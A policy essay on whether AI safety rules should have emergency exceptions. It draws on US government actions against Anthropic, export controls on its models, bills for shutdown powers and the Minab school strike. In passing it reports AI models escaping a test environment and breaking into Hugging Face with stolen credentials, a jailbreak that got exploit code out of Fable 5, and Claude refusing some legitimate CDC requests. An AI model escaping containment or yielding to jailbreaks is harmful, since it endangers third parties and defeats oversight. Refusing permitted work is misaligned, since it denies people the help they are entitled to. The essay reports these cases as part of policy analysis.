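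These clauses make some sense, because if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's strict safeguards may protect nobody. But the company that wants relief decides whether the condition is met, and it may know little about how a rival's safeguards work. The argument also gets weaker when several companies rely on it, since each can treat the others' products as part of the existing danger. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's limits this somewhat. If two companies both made that promise, only the one with stronger safeguards could relax them, and only to a level just above the other's.

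These frameworks started as voluntary policies, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. A clause about rivals can therefore work as an exception to a legal duty. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but a company that relaxes its safeguards as the framework allows may not have broken it, and no official has to approve the change in advance.

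## How have governments used emergency powers over AI so far?

The best-documented uses of exceptional powers over AI all come from the United States, where the government made AI companies report on their models, forced two models off the market, and penalised a company that refused its contract terms. In these cases, the government never suspended an AI safety requirement by declaring a crisis.

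This is weak evidence of restraint, because governments have had few safety requirements to suspend. The EU's main duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect, and the United States has no general testing requirement.

Emergency powers over AI can loosen control by releasing someone from a safety duty, or tighten it by adding a duty or taking a system out of use. The emergency label in budget law loosens a limit, so its history is a better guide to waivers of AI safety rules than to shutdown orders. People put at risk when an agency skips a test may never find out, whereas a company whose product is shut down by the government knows at once and has a strong reason to contest the order.

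Some actions instead compel a developer to supply its product or punish it for refusing. None of the actions in this table relied on a declared national emergency.

| Action | Legal basis | Effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Tightened control | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| Threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | Defense Production Act | Would have compelled a developer | The Pentagon did not carry it out |
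| Supply-chain designations, March 2026 | Two procurement laws | Punished a developer | One court struck down one, another upheld the other |
| Licence requirement, June 2026 | Export control law | Tightened control | The Commerce Department lifted it after 18 days |

### A reporting duty under a Korean War law

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry to make what the military needed. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government how they trained the models, who owned the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. Biden didn't have to declare an emergency, because the act also applies in peacetime.

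In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden stretched the act, which is meant to secure supplies of physical goods, by using it to collect information about risks that had not yet materialised. But the act also lets the president demand information for studies of industry, and Mehra identifies this power as the likely basis for the order. A reporting duty fits the wording of that power much better than a ban would.

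The act had already grown well beyond its original purpose. In 1950 it defined "national defense" as military and atomic energy operations. Congress amended the definition to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 11 attacks. Presidents then used the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra objects to both uses because people could buy substitutes.

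Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed a federal AI safety requirement without any crisis or waiver. The requirement rested on an executive order, so the next president could end it without Congress.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models on the condition that the military not use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were contract terms, not legal requirements. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military was using Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

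In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Of all these episodes, that threat came closest to using an exceptional power to loosen AI safeguards, although it would have overridden a company's own limits rather than a safety law.

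Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

#### Two courts, two answers

In August the district court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The only official justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The court also found that the government had not acted as if it really feared the company. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. The government also had not shown any urgency that would excuse penalising Anthropic before letting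 it respond.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, reasoning that judges would otherwise be managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

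Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The danger that the appeals court described is real. The district court found that Anthropic has no access to its models once the military has installed them, but a model can still refuse a task because of its training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

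That incident is a small example of the conflict that an emergency exception is supposed to resolve, in which a safeguard obstructs an agency's legitimate work. Nobody had to suspend a rule, because Anthropic and its partners changed the agency's access to suit its work. Such changes take time, so they would help less in a sudden crisis unless developers and agencies had already prepared for them.

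### Eighteen days of export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes. Ten days later the Commerce Department required one company to obtain a licence.

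Anthropic had just released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, applied "until further notice" and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

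Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

#### How serious was the danger?

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

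Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that recalling models for such a finding would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

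Anthropic's history with the administration raised the suspicion that the order was another punishment. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, which suggests broader security concerns. OpenAI complied without a public order, so the government treated the two companies differently.

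#### An ordinary law with few conditions

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that an item now needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

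The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 also receives an answer, not the model itself, and the department has traditionally not treated access to cloud computing as an export. The department could reply that rivals can train their own models on those answers, but sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States has not counted as an export just because the software could be copied by working backwards from it.

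The government could have tried a sanctions law that depends on a declared national emergency. According to the essay, that route would have been even weaker legally, partly because the law protects the free exchange of "informational materials". An ordinary export law therefore probably gave the government more freedom than an emergency declaration would have.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

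Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The letter did not define what change in circumstances would be enough to do so.

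The controls had no end date but lasted only 18 days, because both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic was losing the use of its newest products, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. Few people have a comparable reason to object when spending is labeled an emergency.

A quick settlement also meant that Anthropic did not need a court to decide whether the order was legal. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The controls were temporary, but they created a lasting threat against companies that didn't follow the voluntary scheme, without any vote in Congress. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't comply.

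In August five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict a model, which agencies decided, and how a company could appeal. The June order had required officials to decide by 1 August which models the voluntary scheme would cover, but that date passed without a publicly confirmed framework.

### Proposals in Congress

Two of the main proposals would tighten control. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

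Lawmakers from both parties cited the break-in when they introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order would be issued under a law written for that purpose, unlike the letter of 12 June.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to go further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a speech on 2 December, he called AI "a national emergency". Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders's bill had not moved since September, but he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

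Senator Sanders used the word "emergency" to press for an ordinary law, which would need votes in both chambers and would not lapse when the crisis passed. One reason he gave was the possible loss of millions of jobs. That could be an excellent reason to legislate, but a power meant for sudden events would be poorly suited to job losses that build up over years.

Two House members published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Spencer Fane reports that it would block state safety laws for frontier AI for three years, while requiring large developers to publish information about their models and accept independent checks. If Congress passed it, companies would be free of the state duties without anyone having to claim an emergency. Whether the public would be less protected depends on how the new federal duties compare with the state ones.

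### Acting before the emergency

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that growing fear of AI catastrophe could "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before an emergency has happened. Officials would then be too quick to restrict other people, which differs from the drift in budget law, where Congress has been too quick to exempt itself.

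The events of June give this warning some support. The Commerce Department acted on a demonstration by researchers, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm. But officials did not formally invoke emergency powers in June or in 2023. If the trend Frazier fears has begun, it has mostly happened under ordinary laws, where the safeguards in emergency statutes don't apply.

Supporters of shutdown powers can reply that the powers are meant to prevent a catastrophe, so governments should not have to wait for one. The Hugging Face break-in had begun before anyone outside OpenAI knew which company's models were responsible, and a more capable system might do serious damage in that time. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures. Rozenshtein recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had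 argued days before the June letter that such decisions should draw on third-party assessments and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

These conditions would answer part of Frazier's objection, because officials would need evidence of danger before they could act, but they wouldn't specify how much danger is enough. The Homeland Security bill refers to a system's capabilities, and a powerful model may remain capable of catastrophic harm for as long as it exists. A shutdown power based on capability alone could therefore always be available, unless the law also required some sign that the harm was likely or imminent.

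## Should AI safety rules have an emergency exception at all?

Legislators writing an AI safety rule can allow no emergency exception, write a narrow one into the law, or leave the government free to suspend the rule whenever it sees a crisis. The best choice probably depends on the requirement. The case for a narrow exception is good when a check delays a system that someone can later switch off, but poor when skipping the check would let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model. This conclusion is an inference, because the legal scholars whose arguments bear on it wrote about terrorism, economic crises and presidential power, not AI testing.

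### When waiting costs lives

In some crises, obeying a safety rule could kill people. Suppose attackers are using a previously unknown software flaw to shut down hospitals, and a company has an AI system that can find and repair the flaw. If the law requires a month of checks before a hospital can use the system, patients may die during that month. In an epidemic, the same rule could delay a system that predicts which patients will need intensive care.

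This argument holds only if the check causes the delay, which often won't be true. A hospital also has to install the system, connect it to patient records and train staff. If that takes three weeks, waiving a two-week check that could run at the same time saves no time.

The argument also applies only if nobody could have finished the check earlier. A company can test a general tool for repairing software before any attack, but nobody could test a system for diagnosing covid until the disease existed. An exception is therefore most useful for new systems, or new uses of old ones, that the crisis makes necessary.

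Deploying an AI system quickly also does little good if the system doesn't work. The FDA authorized two malaria drugs for covid on the day it received the request, and the drugs turned out not to help.

### How much misuse would cancel the benefit?

Suppose a check takes 10 days and the system would save 20 lives a day. There is a 5 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that would kill 2,000 people unless the check caught it. Waiting would lead to 200 deaths, while skipping the check would lead to 100 on average. An official deciding only this case should skip the check.

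A legislature also has to consider that agencies might use the exception for equally risky systems that nobody needs urgently. Each such misuse would cause 100 deaths on average and save no one. Each proper use saves a net 100 lives, so one misuse for every proper use would cancel the benefit.

Now suppose that users can switch the system off as soon as the flaw appears, so it kills 400 people instead of 2,000. Skipping the check then causes 20 deaths on average, and a proper use of the exception saves 180 lives. Nine misuses would cancel out the benefit of one proper use.

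The numbers are invented, but they show that supporters and opponents of an exception would need to settle how often people would misuse it and how much of the harm could still be stopped. The budget record doesn't supply a rate of misuse, because nobody has counted the misuses. Most emergency money seems to have gone to real crises, but for AI the number of misuses would matter more than the money involved, because an untested system can be just as dangerous in routine use as in a crisis.

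### Bending the law or breaking it

The other main argument for a written exception is that officials will probably ignore a rule they think stops them from preventing a disaster. If the law has no exception, they would be breaking the law, and other officials may learn that the rule is optional. A written exception lets them act legally, provided they meet conditions and leave a record.

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), written after the September 11 attacks, examines how democracies should respond to violent crises. Gross agrees that a flat prohibition won't stop a government that thinks the nation's survival is at stake, but he opposes writing exceptions into the law. He argues that such exceptions are easy to manipulate and tend to become permanent, so a legal system that is repeatedly changed to accommodate emergencies ends up weaker than one whose rules officials occasionally break.

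He proposes that officials who must break a rule do so openly and then answer for it. The public then decides whether to punish the official, through resignation, prosecution, a lawsuit or impeachment, or to approve the act, for example by passing a law that grants immunity or by re-electing a president who authorised it.

Gross's example is a suspect who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and won't say where. He thinks the police will torture the suspect whatever the law says, and that an absolute legal ban on torture may still be right. The police can't be sure that the public will forgive them, so breaking the law is risky even when they expect approval. The tortured suspect may also still receive compensation. Gross separates the practical question of what to do from the moral question of whether every available choice involves a serious wrong, so an official can choose the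 least bad course and still have to answer for it.

Under an AI law built this way, the duty to test would have no exception. A health minister who used an untested system in an epidemic would announce it and face the consequences. Congress can label a salary an emergency without admitting to a breach, but under this law there would be no exception to stretch, and each breach would attract attention.

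The approach fits AI rules badly for two reasons. First, most of these rules bind companies, whose managers don't face voters. A reckless company might treat the fine as a business cost, while a cautious one might refuse to supply a useful system in a real emergency because no official could promise it immunity. Second, many breaches would attract too little public interest for voters to judge them. Voters might care deeply about torture, but few would follow an argument over a skipped software test. If such breaches became common and nobody minded, the rule would weaken in the way supporters of a written exception fear.

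Gross's model therefore seems better suited to outright bans, which officials should almost never want to lift, than to routine testing. He also limits his article to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, so applying it to an epidemic takes it further beyond its original scope.

### What an absolute rule would protect

#### Harm that nobody can undo

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the company nor a government can get all the copies back. In June 2026, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 at short notice after a government order because it controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, other people's copies would have kept running.

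This is a strong reason to allow no exception for publishing the weights of a model that might be dangerous. It is hard to imagine a crisis in which everyone in the world needs the weights at once. Hospitals or agencies that needed the model could use it through the developer's servers.

The argument is weaker for other duties. A hospital can stop using a bad diagnostic system, although that doesn't bring back a patient who has died because of it. Delaying a system to test it can also do permanent harm, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to test first.

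#### Tests under pressure

Testing an AI system is more valuable than usual in a crisis, because the people using it often face unfamiliar conditions and have less time to notice its mistakes. Early evidence for one of the malaria drugs looked promising, but a large trial found no benefit.

But doctors were already giving patients the drug while that trial was running. The episode is better evidence for testing during a crisis than for forbidding all use until testing ends. An absolute rule would also keep the test the legislature chose before the emergency, even if a shorter, different test would reveal more about the danger at hand.

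#### A rivalry without an end

Governments may describe competition with another country over AI as an emergency. The threat could be serious, but it might last for decades, and no event would show that it was over. American war spending after 2001 and Israel's state of emergency both lasted for decades.

A supporter of waivers might reply that falling behind a rival could be worse than using an untested system. If so, that is true every year, which is a reason to change the rule rather than waive it in an emergency. Legislators can vote on whether the benefits of testing justify the lost progress. Defining an emergency as a sudden need would keep most of this dispute out of the exception, provided that the definition was enforced.

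#### Secrecy

Police, military and intelligence agencies can't always publish the evidence for a threat or explain how they are using an AI system, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a waiver is justified or merely convenient. The emergency label on marshals' salaries was at least in a public law, where critics could find it.

Secrecy is a reason to worry about any rule on government AI, with or without an exception, because an agency that works in secret can also break an absolute rule in secret. A written exception may be slightly better, since it can require a record that an inspector with the right clearance could examine later.

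### Trusting the executive

One argument for broad discretion is that legislators write a law years before a crisis and can't know what it will involve, while the executive sees the intelligence as it arrives and can act within hours. This is a good argument in the case of AI, which changes so quickly that a list of permitted emergencies could soon be out of date. However, a developer may know far more than the government about what its system does, and may also be the one asking for the waiver.

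The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are among the best-known defenders of deference to the executive. They think judges should almost always defer to the government while an emergency lasts. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises two common arguments for enforcing the constitution strictly in a crisis. One is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, expanding in each crisis and never fully shrinking back. The other is that frightened people support unwise and excessive policies.

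In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that support for tougher security measures may come from "a simple recalculation of costs". People who learn that a threat is greater than they thought can sensibly accept more intrusion without panicking.

#### Do powers shrink back?

The evidence is mixed on whether emergency measures outlast the emergency. US agencies skipped public comment on fewer regulations after the pandemic, and the EU's general escape clause ended on schedule. But France kept several of its emergency police powers, and many US national emergencies have never ended.

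Gross gives larger examples of lasting change, including the growth of presidential power during the Great Depression and the Second World War, and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security after 2001. He accepts that emergencies aren't the only reason executives have grown stronger, because modern societies also need more from their governments. A change can also last because people came to think it was a good idea.

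A better test of growing executive power, from Vermeule (2008), is whether executives gain more authority in emergencies than rational legislators would give them. Some increase may be right, so by this standard a rise in AI waivers after a cyberattack would not by itself show abuse.

The same standard counts against much of the routine spending that Congress has labelled as emergency spending, since Congress could have set higher caps instead. The defence against the charge of panic does not help with these cases either, because the negotiators of the 2023 side deal planned their labels calmly.

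#### When the emergency is invented

Deference is also risky if the government can make up the crisis. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that partisanship, gridlock and the manipulation of information have made it easier and more tempting for presidents to invent one. The essay recommends that courts stop deferring when they have reason to think officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. It adds that this matters even more when the government invokes national security.

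The Cato Institute argues that if courts let officials use words such as "emergency" or "invasion" to claim powers in normal times, those words no longer limit anything.

These proposals would still allow deference to an honest official who is mistaken. They also depend on someone bringing a case and obtaining the facts, which would be difficult if the AI system were secret.

Someone can accept Posner and Vermeule's view of judges and still reject broad discretion over AI rules. Their argument is mainly about how closely courts should review the government. It doesn't require a legislature to let officials suspend any safety rule on any grounds. A legislature could name the duties that officials may waive and leave them considerable freedom to judge when a crisis justifies a waiver.

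### Emergency powers for good

Some scholars think governments should sometimes be able to use emergencies to improve policy permanently. On the traditional view, emergency measures must be necessary and proportionate, and may only return society to how it was before the crisis. Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, argue that courts should also uphold some measures that go further, if they meet four conditions:

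- a severe crisis has occurred
- the procedure is transparent and the measure has a time limit
- there is broad political consensus
- the measure doesn't discriminate against vulnerable groups, even indirectly

They apply this test to several cases. President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes because leaders of both parties supported it. Next Generation EU, a pandemic recovery programme that nearly doubled the EU's budget, also passes. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt fail for lack of consensus.

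Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply on behalf of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation that crises can create artificial consensus. Fear increases support for the government and makes opponents reluctant to speak, but a measure that transforms policy will outlast that mood. They also dispute the car industry example. The Senate had voted down a rescue bill, and Bush used money that Congress had provided for financial institutions. They think the way to demonstrate consensus is to pass a law.

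In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos answer that consensus is only one requirement of their test. A measure that everyone supports would still fail if it placed an unfair burden on a vulnerable group. They intend the test for courts in stable democracies, and they would keep time limits.

The answer about time limits isn't fully convincing, because a measure meant to transform society has to have lasting effects. Chachko and Linos themselves mention a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, that proposed making key parts of Next Generation EU permanent. But their critics' preferred route also has a drawback, because a divided legislature may fail to act in a crisis that needs new policy.

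A waiver that allowed an AI system to be used during an epidemic would probably fall under the traditional test, because its purpose would be a return to normal. The dispute would matter more if a government used the epidemic to permanently exempt all medical AI from testing. Under Chachko and Linos's conditions, that change would need support across party lines and protection for the patients most at risk.

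The budget record is a reason to be wary of relying on consensus. Leaders of both parties supported the 2023 side deal, and the future taxpayers who would bear the cost had no part in it. The deal would still fail Chachko and Linos's test because its routine items did not respond to a severe crisis. But both parties might also agree that a rivalry with China justified fewer AI tests, and people later harmed by an untested system would have had no say either.

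### Does the comparison with budgets hold?

The budget comparison is stronger on some points than on others.

| Question | Emergency spending | Waiver of an AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains at once? | Politicians and the recipients of the money | The developer, or the agency that wants the system |
| Who may pay later? | Future taxpayers | People the system harms |
| Who decides? | Congress and the president, about their own limits | Usually an official, about a company or agency |
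| Can anyone reverse it? | The government can repay the debt | Users can switch off some systems, but nobody can recall published weights |
| Can outsiders measure it? | Mostly, in dollars | They can count waivers if agencies publish them, but not easily compare the risks |

The incentives to suspend budget rules and AI safety rules are similar, but the later harm is less certain for AI. Every borrowed dollar adds to the debt, while most skipped safety tests will probably do no visible harm. That could make AI waivers harder to resist, because an agency that has skipped ten tests without an accident will find it easy to argue for skipping another.

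The comparison is weaker when a regulator decides whether to exempt a company. Congress may lose its own programmes if it refuses an exemption, but a regulator that refuses a company's request does not. The regulator may also be blamed if it grants the request and the system fails, so it has more reason to refuse. This difference shrinks when a minister also wants the system, and it mostly disappears for the government's own AI, because US agencies grant their own waivers. The budget record is therefore a better guide to waivers for government agencies than to waivers for companies.

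Repayment has no real equivalent in AI safety. Even a slow timetable for repaying emergency borrowing, like those in Switzerland and Germany, eventually restores the money. A developer can run a postponed test later, but the result only shows how much danger people were in and doesn't help anyone already harmed.

The use of AI waivers is also harder to measure than emergency spending. Lett could add up 35 years of emergency spending because the laws gave amounts. Counting AI waivers would reveal little about their total risk, because a list of 200 might contain 199 minor ones and one that put thousands of people at risk. Someone would have to estimate the danger of each system, and the skipped tests were partly meant to provide that estimate.

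Small breaches could also be more dangerous under AI safety rules than under budget rules. If Congress overspends by 1 per cent, the government is slightly further in debt. But a safety test may exist to catch one rare, disastrous flaw, so leaving 1 per cent of systems untested could defeat much of its purpose.

The budget record is good evidence of how people behave when they can grant themselves an exception. But it can't show how many deaths an AI exception would prevent or cause, so it isn't a case for having no exception.

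### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was converted more than a decade earlier. Staff had just called parents to collect their children. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children.

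US forces used AI to help them attack quickly. O'Connor (2026) describes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* how the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform made by Palantir.

The strike involved no known waiver of an AI safety rule. The EU AI Act doesn't cover military systems, and the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons doesn't seem to apply either, because Maven assists people who still make the decisions. The strike is relevant because it tests the argument that the need for speed in a crisis can justify fewer checks.

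#### Who was responsible?

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites three sources who said that early damage assessments, finished within a week, also suggested that it was. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission said in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime.

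President Trump disputes this. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

#### What went wrong?

Accounts of the cause come mostly from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets didn't know. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) summarises reports that the analyst recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Later warnings that the intelligence was old were reportedly ignored for "expediency". The letter treats these reports as unconfirmed.

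The role of AI is the least certain part. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked at whether AI models or other data systems were to blame. It also said that Claude, Anthropic's model, doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. O'Connor cites reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with the outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in March the US military command for the region declined to comment on whether AI had a role, citing the investigation.

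An old database entry could also have misled planners without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

#### Was there time to check?

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but planners could have spent longer on each, since many teams could work at once and review targets before the war began. The administration had spent weeks planning the attack.

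The total reached 13,000 after a month, or about 400 a day after the first day. The first day was therefore the fastest, and it was also the day planners had the most time to prepare for. If the reports of ignored warnings are accurate, urgency is a poor excuse for overlooking the school. A commander might reasonably rush to hit a missile launcher that was about to move, but a building stays in place and can be checked again before a strike.

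The speed of AI-assisted targeting may still have made mistakes more likely. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks.

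Lewis also thinks AI could help prevent these mistakes, but says militaries rarely ask for tools that do so. A program that compared the target list with public records might have flagged the school. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) points out that publicly available data clearly showed the building was a school.

Testing Maven before its release might not have prevented the strike, because the reported fault was in the data. A duty to check each target against recent information would have been more useful, but a commander in a hurry would most want to waive that duty. Some of this checking had already weakened before the war. A former official told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to a civilian protection office had stopped its work on updating the lists of sites that forces must not strike.

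#### Answering for it afterwards

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is failing to check the results of operations that use AI, whoever made the decision. The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike has been slow. An officer submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, then held on to it, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Cohen reported the same month that commanders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike.

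The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the attack. In 2021, it took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul. Congress and the public can't yet judge how much AI contributed to the deaths in Minab, or whether anyone had a good reason to skip a check. The kind of public judgment that Gross proposes can't begin until the government acknowledges what it did.

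## How could an AI emergency exception be kept from becoming routine?

A legislature can restrict an AI emergency exception by limiting what counts as an emergency, who decides, which duties officials may lift and how long a waiver lasts. It can also require whoever uses the exception to do something burdensome afterwards. No country has a record of using such limits on AI waivers, so the evidence comes from budgets, emergency powers and public health, and applying it to AI is an inference.

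### A trigger that outsiders can check

The trigger is the condition that must be met before anyone can use the exception. If it is vague, officials can treat routine needs or slowly developing problems as emergencies, as Congress did with marshals' salaries. The Cato Institute suggests replacing vague phrases such as "national security" with concrete conditions, though it admits that this could still fail.

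The trigger for an AI exception might be a concrete event, such as an attack that cuts a hospital off from its patient records. Outsiders could check whether that had happened, but they could argue indefinitely about whether "public security" was at risk. The law could also require that nobody could reasonably have finished the safety check before the crisis, so a developer would gain nothing by putting off its tests.

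The American five-part test defines an emergency well but has achieved little because nobody applies it. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Emergency Spending Accountability Act* (2025), would require the committee responsible for a spending bill to explain in writing why each emergency item was necessary and how it met the legal definitions of "emergency" and "unanticipated". If a spending bill reached the House without a committee report, the explanation would have to appear in the Congressional Record first.

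The Cato Institute thinks this would at least expose the weakest claims. But the bill doesn't make anyone responsible for rejecting bad explanations, so committees could satisfy it with the standard paragraphs that Blum feared. An AI law would need a reviewer who could refuse a waiver when the stated reasons didn't match the facts.

Concrete triggers can also be too narrow. A law that listed only cyberattacks and epidemics would not cover a chemical spill. The legislature could add a trigger during the crisis by an ordinary vote, which would be slower but would keep officials from stretching the existing ones.

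### Separate decisions on the crisis and the waiver

An agency that wants to use a system shouldn't also decide whether there is a crisis. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) describes a strict version of this rule in republican Rome. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator with emergency powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so both had a reason to resist unless the need was real. A dictator could serve for at most six months, and none of the roughly ninety dictators Rome had over three centuries broke that limit.

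Ackerman doesn't want to revive the office, because a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader in the middle of a crisis. But an AI law could borrow the separation by having a cybersecurity agency or public health institute certify the crisis and a different regulator decide whether a particular system could skip a particular check.

South Africa's disaster law similarly divides the decision between two officials. The head of a national disaster centre must classify an event as a national disaster before a minister can declare a state of disaster, as the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa explained in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* (2024). By contrast, a US agency's chief AI officer both promotes AI and grants the agency's waivers.

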